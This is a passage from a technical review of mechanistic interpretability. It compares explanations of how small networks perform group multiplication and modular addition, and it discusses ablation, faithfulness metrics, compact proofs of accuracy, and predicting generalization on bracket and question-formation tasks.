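where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when c = ab. In modular addition the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice that of the Clock.

The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer on S₅, the group of rearrangements of five items, and examined one network closely. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its logits. The sign representation is +1 for a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. When the researchers kept only these two components of the logits, the test loss fell by 70%.

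Chughtai and colleagues reported the same algorithm in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups. But which representations a network used, and how many, varied with its random starting weights. They concluded that universality holds in a weak form, in which all networks draw on one family of circuits, but not in a strong form, in which they all learn the same circuits. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since used the same mathematics to study how such networks develop during training.

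Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on S₅ and on S₆, the rearrangements of six objects, and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input a neuron received from each rearrangement took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup.

One of their examples is a neuron that checks whether the object starting in place 5 ends in place 1. Suppose the rearrangement carried out first moves that object to place j, and the other moves whatever is in place k to place 1. The first contributes 2j − 6 to the neuron's input and the other contributes 6 − 2k, so the total is

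(2j − 6) + (6 − 2k) = 2(j − k).

The total is zero exactly when j = k, meaning the object ends in place 1. ReLU passes on only positive totals, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative ones. One of the two neurons is therefore active whenever the object ends somewhere else, and the network can then lower the score of every answer that would put the object in place 1. The 25 combinations of starting place and final place are more than enough to identify each rearrangement. The 24 rearrangements that move the object from place 5 to a given place form a coset, and they all have the same effect on the neuron.

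Stander and colleagues took 128 networks trained on S₅ and removed the neurons that had not settled on cosets. Accuracy did not change in 126 of the networks. They found no sign that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, apart from those of the sign representation, which are single numbers. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what the pair described above computes. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict.

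Both accounts fit the logits because their scores differ only by a constant. The trace of a standard matrix is the number of objects that its rearrangement leaves in place, minus 1. The trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is therefore the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. So we cannot tell from the logits whether a network counts these agreements or multiplies matrices.

Whether two networks count as the same can also depend on which account is used. Stander and colleagues found that coset circuits for one ten-element subgroup relied on different irreducible representations in different runs. These circuits are different under the matrix account but the same under the coset account.

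### A structure that fits both accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both research teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. A small set of vectors, which the representation's matrices only rearrange, connects the neurons. For the standard representation of S₅, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each matrix rearranges them just as the corresponding element of S₅ rearranges five objects.

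Let u and u′ be two of these vectors, possibly the same one, and let v be another vector that stays fixed throughout the circuit. The neuron for u and u′ adds

−(u · ρ(c)u′) × ReLU(u · ρ(a)v − v · ρ(b)u′)

to the logit of c. Its weights come from the entries of a single representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. They are also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found, because ρ(b)u′ can only be one of five vectors. The neuron is silent if ab carries u′ to u. Otherwise it may fire, and it then lowers most the answers that would carry u′ to u, which cannot include the right one. This is the same check as following an object from place 5 to place 1.

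Wu and colleagues proved that weights with both of the earlier properties must have this form, although neither property is enough alone. Their account also explains why networks learn the standard representation of S₅ much more often than the standard representation multiplied by the sign, which Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. Both use 4 × 4 matrices, but the smallest set of shuffled vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the sign-multiplied one. A circuit needs a neuron for every pair, so the sign-multiplied representation takes at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard one.

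The reconciliation is incomplete. Wu and colleagues tried to prove how accurate each of the 100 networks they trained was, and concluded that they understood only about half of them. In many of the others, v varied from neuron to neuron or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. All 100 networks had both of the earlier properties, so checking only those properties had made the networks seem better understood than they were.

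Recent work suggests that the choice of representation is more regular than Chughtai and colleagues thought. Jeong and colleagues calculated before training that S₅ has two equally small sets of patterns that could support a full solution, one for each of the representations with 4 × 4 matrices. All 20 of their unmodified networks learned the set used by the coset circuit, even when the other set was stronger in the random starting weights. But when they raised the other set's initial share of the embedding from about 13% to 18%, all ten networks they tested learned that set. They do not know why networks normally learn the coset circuit's set. The difference between 25 and 100 neurons is a plausible reason, but their experiments did not test it.

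### Approximate cosets

The same coset explanation does not work for the network that adds modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, the only subgroups are 0 by itself and the whole group, so there are no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the definition.

The argument starts with the Chinese remainder theorem. If n is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, then a number's remainders after division by those factors determine its remainder modulo n. For example, 4 + 3 is odd, so its remainder modulo 6 is in {1, 3, 5}. The sum also leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3, so its remainder modulo 6 is in {1, 4}. Only 1 is in both of these cosets.

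A network can also find the answer by adding waves, without intersecting any sets. On the numbers 0 to 5, a wave of frequency 3 has one value on even numbers and another on odd ones. A wave of frequency 2 has the same value on 0 and 3, on 1 and 4, and on 2 and 5. If the right answer is 1 and each wave peaks on the coset that contains it, the waves add up to 2 at 1, 0.5 at 3 and 5, 0 at 4, and −1.5 at 0 and 2. The total is highest at 1 because 1 is the only number in both cosets.

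Modulo 113, no coset consists of several numbers with exactly the same value, but some sets of numbers come close. At frequency 14, numbers 8 apart are neighbors on the circle, so 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 have nearly equal values on a wave that peaks at 17. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In their "approximate Chinese remainder theorem", a network uses a few frequencies, finds approximate cosets that contain the answer at each one, and adds the results. The right answer gets the largest total because it is near the middle of the approximate cosets at every frequency.

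They claim that Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs all carry out this plan. To test this, they trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers under many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They then replaced each first-layer neuron's input with the best-fitting sum of a wave in a and a wave in b at the same frequency. The networks remained fully accurate across a wide range of settings. In transformers with several layers, the fit for neurons in later layers also had to include waves in a + b.

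McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks will use exact or approximate cosets for every group. Their experiments cover only modular addition, and for permutations they rely on Stander and colleagues. They also think that work refutes the matrix account, a conclusion that is too strong if Wu and colleagues are right. The appendix by McCracken and colleagues describes each wave as a rotation matrix projected onto one direction, much like the weights that Wu and colleagues found in the permutation group S₅.

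### How many frequencies are enough

The plan leads to an estimate of how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it uses m equally strong frequencies chosen at random. The right answer then scores m, and McCracken and colleagues ask when it will beat every wrong answer by more than d × m, a margin of d per frequency. They estimate that this happens with probability at least r if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2r)) / (ln(π/d) − 1).

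A wrong answer can score nearly as high as the right one only if the two lie close together on every circle. Each additional frequency multiplies the probability of this by a roughly constant factor, about 0.29 when d is 0.1. The number of wrong answers grows in proportion to n, so the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

For n = 113 and d = 0.1, the denominator is 2.45. With r = 0.5, the numerator is 9.45 and the result is 3.86, so four frequencies are enough. With r = 0.95, the numerator is 14.06 and the result is 5.75, so six are needed. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered uses five.

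This agreement depends heavily on the choice of d. With equal weights, that transformer's five frequencies give the right answer a lead of 2.41, or 0.48 per frequency. For d = 0.48, the formula requires 11 frequencies even at r = 0.5. The derivation uses approximations that are poor for margins this large, so the higher figure does not refute the formula, but the match at d = 0.1 only weakly supports it. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which values of d and r suit a real network. The frequencies that networks learn are also not entirely random. Among the MLPs they trained to add modulo 91, those that used frequency 2 were less likely to also use 1 or 4.

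How the number of frequencies grows with n is better evidence. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs for n from 3 to 4,999, and transformers of both kinds for n up to 4,013. In all three designs, the number of frequencies rose roughly with the logarithm of n. The exception is MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which use about n/2 frequencies. Adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number sharply, and the researchers do not know why.

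### The shape of the representations

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that Clock and Pizza networks have nearly the same internal geometry. They take all the neurons that share a frequency and treat their inputs, before ReLU, as a cloud with one point for each pair of numbers. If every neuron adds a wave in a and a wave in b with equal phases, they prove that the cloud is a flat disc with coordinates

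(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)).

This is twice the midpoint that the Pizza algorithm uses. If the two phases are independent, the cloud is a torus (the surface of a doughnut) with coordinates cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied this method to Model A and Model B, the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs formed a disc in both, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance at the frequency examined in each. In networks that received the two embeddings side by side, the inputs formed a torus. Adding the torus's coordinates for a to those for b produces the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all these networks as one family. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular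 Addition*, a shorter statement of the argument by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, makes the milder claim that both kinds of transformer have Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like combinations later.

The disc in Model B is good evidence that attention does not do all the multiplying there, just as it did not in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. But Model B's accuracy on a single circle, unlike Model A's, does not depend on a − b, as it would if the disc were the whole explanation. Model B must therefore carry some information outside the disc, perhaps in the remaining 1% of the variance or along the path around the MLP.

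### What a shared plan leaves out

Parts of the unification are so loose that they come close to covering every network without explaining any. McCracken and colleagues prove that wave-shaped neurons are active only on approximate cosets or combinations of them, but their definition sets no useful limit on how far an approximate coset can extend. For example, a wave of frequency 14 that peaks at 17 is positive at 57 of the 113 numbers, and all 57 count as a single approximate coset. The researchers acknowledge that any wave-shaped function satisfies the theorem. The substantive claim is that trained neurons are wave-shaped, and the evidence for that comes from their experiments.

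The researchers also count opposite results as support for their theory. Networks trained modulo 66 preferred frequencies with exact cosets, which the researchers take as a sign that networks tend toward using the Chinese remainder theorem. In 100,000 runs modulo 91, the networks showed no such preference, which the researchers take as a sign that networks do the same thing whether or not the modulus is prime. Different settings might explain why the results differ, but if the theory fits either result, it does not predict which one will occur.

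The shared plan also omits how a network combines a and b. The tests on single circles showed that this affects which pairs a damaged network gets wrong. For example, the Pizza algorithm's steps imply that rounding the weights or removing neurons should cause errors first on pairs whose difference makes the right answer score only slightly higher than the others. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem alone doesn't imply this.

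McCracken and colleagues answer with an analogy to breadth-first search, which explores a network of connected points by visiting all the neighbors of the starting point, then all of their neighbors, and so on. One programmer might track the points with a linked list and another with a queue, and the compiled programs could look very different, but both would be breadth-first search. In their view, the Clock and the Pizza are likewise two ways of computing the features that the same plan requires. They say that earlier researchers used "algorithm" to mean what a single circuit does, whereas they themselves use it to mean the strategy of the whole network.

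On that definition, they have a good case that the networks share an algorithm, and much of the dispute is about what "algorithm" means. A shared plan can still be informative. If a program uses breadth-first search, we know that it finds a route with the fewest steps, however it stores the points. Similarly, the approximate Chinese remainder theorem explains why a handful of frequencies can single out one answer among thousands. But estimating how much memory the search program needs requires knowing how it stores the points, and predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing how it combines the two numbers.

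## Ablation and proof as tests of an explanation

A claim that a network uses an algorithm can be wrong, however broadly someone defines the algorithm. Researchers usually test such claims by ablation. Since 2024, some have also tried to turn explanations into mathematical proofs, which is a stricter test.

### Faithfulness, completeness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the network computes, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a model that has an extra component for explaining its decisions. If that component learned from explanations people wrote, its output will probably sound sensible but may not describe how the model decided. Correct mathematics can also make an explanation plausible. For example, the Clock algorithm would have been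 a plausible but unfaithful account of Model A, which Zhong and colleagues found uses the Pizza algorithm.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only indirectly and their measures rest on different assumptions. For circuits, three widely used criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, K any group of the circuit's parts, and F the average performance of whatever is left running. The circuit is

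- faithful if F(C) is close to F(M);
- complete if, for every K, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K);
- minimal if, for every part v, there is some K such that removing v as well as K clearly changes F.

Suppose a network contains two independent copies of the Clock and an analyst finds only one. That copy gives the right answers alone, so it passes the first test. Removing it from the network leaves the other copy to produce the answers, but removing it from the circuit leaves nothing, so the explanation is faithful but incomplete. The test for minimality first removes a set K of other parts, because parts with overlapping jobs can hide each other's contributions. To test one attention head in GPT-2 small, the researchers first removed three others. Removing that head as well cut the circuit's score from 2.12 to 0.97.

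Faithfulness in this technical sense concerns only outputs, so an account of what a faithful circuit's parts do may still be wrong. A circuit can also outperform the model it is supposed to explain. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies 189 attention heads that a language model uses to pick up labels from examples in its prompt. With one kind of label, the right answer's average lead was 0.55 in the intact model and 0.89 with only the circuit running. With a random set of heads, it was −0.64, so the chosen heads clearly matter. But the rest of the model must have reduced the right answer's lead, and a full account of the model's behavior would have to include that.

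### What an ablation supports

Removing a component from a network shows whether the network needs it, at least under the conditions of the experiment. It doesn't show what the component computes, and the result depends on what researchers put in the component's place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeated the faithfulness test on the GPT-2 circuit. Replacing the parts outside the circuit with values from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and the scores rose when the averages came from more prompts. The paper concludes that a different method might have led the original researchers to a different circuit and so to a different algorithm.

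Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed an attention layer from a language model, a later attention layer partly compensated by increasing its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. Measuring only the final drop therefore underestimates the head's direct contribution by more than half.

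Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these later components are not responding to damage. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and in each they found one or two neurons that carried over half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons gradually. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal signal, 0 is the midpoint between the neuron's values for a true statement and its false partner, and −1 is the partner's value. Within that range, a later component's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line,

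contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the varied signal. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal even in the intact model, and weakening the signal weakens the opposition. Of the 81 later components examined, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the values in between with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. What looks like repair is then mostly the easing of a resistance that was always there.

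The same scale shows why setting a neuron to zero doesn't necessarily delete its information. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Replacing either value with their midpoint, 2, removes the distinction. Zero is at λ = −2, beyond the value for the false statement, so setting the neuron to zero pushes the model toward "false" harder than a false statement would.

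Values like these may never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention put networks into states outside their natural range. It is easy to see how this could happen on the circles used for modular addition. If a researcher takes the horizontal coordinate from a number at (1, 0) and the vertical coordinate from a number at (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and represents no number. This does no harm if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues constructed a small example with four inputs and three neurons:

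u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the units u₁, u₂ and u₃ add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. The natural inputs for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₂. The natural inputs for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units. A researcher who wants to find what separates the classes might add the difference between their averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B input. The network then answers A. But the whole sum comes from u₃, which is inactive for every natural input, so the experiment does not show how the network normally recognizes A. In a real network, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

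When Nanda and colleagues removed waves from the logits, no later computation could distort the result by compensating for the removal or being damaged by it, because the logits are the network's final output. For the same reason, these ablations test only the form of that output.

Even a series of successful interventions may not favor one explanation over another. Stander and colleagues used interventions to support their coset account of group multiplication. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that they knew could not fit the account, and the results still seemed to support it. They conclude that an intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation but is weaker evidence for one.

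### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that the field's usual tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

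They searched in two ways. First, they ran every possible part of the network alone and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or roughly 45,500 in all. Second, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent an algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted only if swapping the neurons' activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for both algorithms.

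Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. A network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Interpretation could still work despite these counts. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so it puts few constraints on what a neuron might stand for. Networks that learned up to four logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate. The first search also tested only whether a circuit works alone, and many of the 85 would probably fail a test of completeness. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They doubt a preference for simplicity would be enough, since there is little reason to reject a quite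 different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

The second method is meaningless without limits on how an algorithm's steps may correspond to activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated correspondence can match any network to any algorithm. Running more trials doesn't help either. He et al. certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, with a controlled risk of error. But the claim that a pair of attention heads can carry the answer means only that at least one such pair exists. There may be others, and the claim doesn't specify what the heads compute.

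Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation must be unique. Physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, which posit different quantities but predict the same experimental results. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might similarly accept several explanations. But an explanation of generalization must at least guarantee the right answers on unseen inputs, and passing an ablation test does not establish that it does.

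### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed testing an explanation by using it to prove that a network's accuracy over all its inputs is at least some number b. Running the network on every input gives the best possible b, but this brute-force proof is as long as it could be and requires no understanding of the network. Proving b = 0 takes no work, because it is true of every network. A good explanation should let one argument cover many inputs, so it should shorten the proof without lowering b much. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it grades an explanation on accuracy and simplicity together.

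An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a network with zeros or averages. A proof is stricter because it must assume that those parts take the most harmful values possible, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. The proof remains valid even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation will usually yield a poor bound.

The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks started from different random weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. The researchers built 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this explanation, and four of them show the trade-off.

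| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million lists | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use a cheaper approximation of the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on every simpler list with the same largest and last numbers, it must also be right on lists that mix their contents. Using this fact makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. Later reductions in length lower the bound more. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention depended more purely on the size of the numbers, so a more faithful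 explanation does seem to give a better bound.

But a bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. When Gross and colleagues approximated the path around the attention head, one way of limiting the error gave a bound of 63.3% and another gave 0.0003%, although the explanation and the networks were the same.

The main obstacle to a proof is that small errors accumulate. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors of size 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless someone can show why they cancel. In the Max-of-4 networks, the attention scores come from several matrices multiplied together. Simplifying each matrix separately caused little actual error, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger and made the bound worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often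 no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, an explanation could be faithful and still fail the test.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to their networks for rearranging five objects. They used their explanation to build an idealized copy of each network, in which the right answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs. They calculated how far the trained network's scores could differ from the copy's. Wherever that difference is smaller than the margin, the trained network must be right. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. A proof based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any of them. Wu and colleagues don't take this as a refutation, since the coset account describes real features of the weights. They consider a poor bound only weak evidence against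 an explanation, though they see a tight one as strong evidence for it.

### The MLP layer as an integral

*Modular addition without black-boxes* applied the same kind of test to its explanation of how the MLP of a Pizza network with p = 59 doubles angles. According to this explanation, a sum over neurons approximates an integral. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input, which doesn't show how the MLP does it.

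For the proof, set aside the half of ReLU that only passes on a weighted sum. What remains of the integral, for one frequency, is the area under the curve

h(φ) = |cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)| · cos(wc + 2φ)

as φ runs over a full circle. Imagine each neuron as a rectangle with height h(φ), where φ is the neuron's phase, and a width proportional to its weight. Sorted by phase and placed side by side, the rectangles approximate this area, and the proof has to limit the error.

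The slope of h is never steeper than 2, so at a distance x from the phase where a neuron sets the height of its rectangle, the curve is at most 2x above or below the rectangle's top. If the rectangle extends a distance d to each side, its error is at most 2d². This limit doesn't depend on a, b or c, so the limits for all the rectangles can be added up once for all inputs. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't require running the network on any of the 3,481 pairs. For 128 evenly spaced neurons with equal weights, the total limit would be about 18% of the typical area.

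Real neurons are less regular, and their output phases are not exactly twice their input phases. Once the proof allows for both, its error limits for the four frequencies range from 48% to 70%, while the actual errors are only 3% to 5%. The gap arises mainly because the proof treats every rectangle's error as if it had the same sign. Overlaps and gaps between neighboring rectangles partly cancel, but the researchers had no way to prove how much without a lot of computation. Gross and colleagues had met the same obstacle.

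A limit below 100% shows that the integral describes a real part of the MLP's output for every pair. But the limit concerns the size of that output rather than the network's accuracy. An error of 48% could be enough to make the network give a wrong answer, so the proof doesn't guarantee a single correct sum. The account also doesn't fit every network equally well. Of 151 networks, 100 had neurons that all read and wrote the same frequency. Across the key frequencies of those 100, the actual errors were below about 12% of the typical area in 82% of cases, and the median proved limit in those cases was 47% of the typical area.

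### Proofs for larger networks

So far, people have had to write a new proof for each kind of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how one could in principle generate proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of several layers with a single list of features. The researchers tried this on a small language model that writes children's stories. The resulting bound was useless for the whole model but informative within a single MLP layer. Much of the error arose because the proof treats features separately even when they affect the same neuron.

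Other researchers prove that an explanation agrees with a network, without proving that the network is right. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that search image networks for circuits guaranteed to match the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins for the layers of language models. They proved an upper limit on how far a stand-in could differ from the real layer when words are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, both this limit and the largest difference they could produce rose in later layers, so the stand-ins were less faithful there and the higher limit was not only a result of overly cautious proofs. Retraining one stand-in with the limit as part of its objective reduced the limit by about 90%.

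### What a proof shows about generalization

A proof about a finite task covers the inputs left out of training as well as those the network trained on. Checking every input by brute force does this too, and gives a tighter bound, but a shorter proof also shows why the network succeeds, because it traces the correct answers on both sets of inputs to the same features of the weights. In the networks that Wu and colleagues could explain, the answer to a held-out pair is correct because an idealized copy of the network favors the correct answer by the same margin for every pair, and the trained network is close enough to that copy. Such a proof need not single out one explanation, since two descriptions could yield equally short proofs and equally tight bounds, and either would then explain why the network succeeds on unseen inputs.

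These proofs would work just as well for weights that someone had written by hand, so they don't explain why gradient descent found a solution that generalizes. They also apply only to the stated set of inputs. A proof about lists of four numbers implies nothing about lists of five, and its accuracy figure assumes that every list is equally likely.

Proofs would be most useful where brute force is impossible. Gross and colleagues chose lists of four because the brute-force proof was already impractical for longer ones. For longer lists, a compact proof could guarantee accuracy on inputs that nobody had run. Unlike the bounds from learning theory, it would hold with certainty for one particular network. But it would still require a formal definition of the right answer, which is easy to give for the largest number in a list but not for a good translation.

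## Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input

People who use a network often need to know how it will handle inputs unlike its training data. A good explanation of generalization should let them predict this, which a proof about a fixed set of inputs does not let them do. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) makes such prediction a standard for interpretability. If researchers have found a real mechanism instead of a quirk of their data, they should be able to predict the network's behavior on inputs where the mechanism still works but rival shortcuts fail.

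Predicting how a network will behave on new kinds of input is the hardest test of an explanation. Several rules may fit the familiar inputs, so accuracy on those inputs cannot show which rule the network follows. A component may also behave differently on new inputs, so a description that was accurate before can become wrong. Modular addition does not provide this test because all its possible inputs fit in a short list. Lee and colleagues think a full understanding of a model might make these predictions possible, but they consider detecting failures of generalization a significant challenge for current methods.

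### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li and colleagues designed their bracket task so that the training data leave the rule open. Small transformers read a string of opening and closing brackets and label it true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. By the counting rule, the string is true if

o(n) = c(n).

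The nesting rule also requires

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n,

so that every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match. In training, the true strings satisfied both rules and the false strings satisfied neither. The new strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order. For example, `())(` is true by the counting rule but false by the nesting rule, because its third symbol has nothing to close.

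The researchers trained 270 networks with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three settings of weight decay, including none. They also varied the starting weights and the order of the training data. Every network correctly labeled at least 99% of held-out strings of the familiar kind. They then measured how often each network answered "false" on 1,000 new strings. The score is 0% for a network that only counts and 100% for one that follows the nesting rule perfectly.

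A plot that placed networks with similar outputs close together showed three clusters. One followed the counting rule and another leaned toward the nesting rule. The 18 networks in the smallest cluster answered "true" if the first symbol was an opening bracket and "false" otherwise. They scored about 55%, because about 55% of the new strings start with a closing bracket. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones.

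Li and colleagues suspect that these 18 networks contain a vestigial circuit, which helped early in training and later became unnecessary. On this account, the networks learned to suppress the circuit on familiar strings, but the suppression fails on new ones. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Weight decay might have removed the circuit. Many other one-layer networks scored near 55% for a time before they settled on counting. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not locate the circuit in the weights. If they are right, a circuit with no visible effect on familiar inputs can determine the answers on new ones.

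Depth had a large effect. Of the 66 networks that always followed the counting rule, 61 had one layer. Two-layer networks mostly leaned toward nesting, while three-layer networks varied widely. Only 28 networks, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90%, and only three answered "false" every time. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks toward counting but two-layer networks toward nesting. If weight decay favours simple solutions, as researchers often say, then which rule counts as simple seems to depend on the network. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could also shift a network's score by more than 90 percentage points.

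### Forecasting the rule from familiar strings

The networks produce their answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues examined which brackets each attention head attended to most from that position. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point, as at the third symbol of `())(`. Some heads consistently separated violations from other positions. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

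Nearly all the hierarchical heads were either violation-detecting or sign-matching. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations than to other positions. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. Among networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both. No hierarchical head appeared in a first layer, which may explain why one-layer networks never learned the nesting rule.

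A hierarchical head was a good sign that a network would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Of the two-layer and three-layer networks that had one on familiar strings, 96% scored above 50% on the new ones. But about a third of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head.

Li and colleagues also compared this forecast with one based on five summary statistics of attention, such as the largest weight, and another based only on the network's depth, width and weight decay. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Random guessing would give 0.5.

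| Basis of the forecast | Training settings seen before | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing a network's training settings was more useful for predicting its behaviour than looking inside it when those settings were familiar. The settings were almost useless for new combinations, where the attention heads still helped, though a score of 0.73 leaves many errors.

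The researchers repeated the exercise with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. From "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model had to produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause would give the right question for every training sentence. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary produces an ungrammatical question beginning with "Doesn't".

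In 59 of the 79 models, an early head attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences. About 76% of these models favored the main-clause rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 did too, so the head's attention helped predict which rule a model would favor, but far from perfectly.

### Heads that oppose the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads in the bracket networks carry out the nesting rule by making every head spread its attention evenly over the string. A network can still follow the nesting rule with even attention. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing one as −1, even attention in an early layer gives each position the average so far, which is negative exactly at violations. The network can flag those positions, and a later layer can detect whether any are flagged.

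For this test, the researchers classified heads by their behavior on the new strings. Networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at the nesting rule after the ablation, as expected if these heads help carry it out. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at it, so these heads worked against the rule even though they were more common in networks that followed it. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

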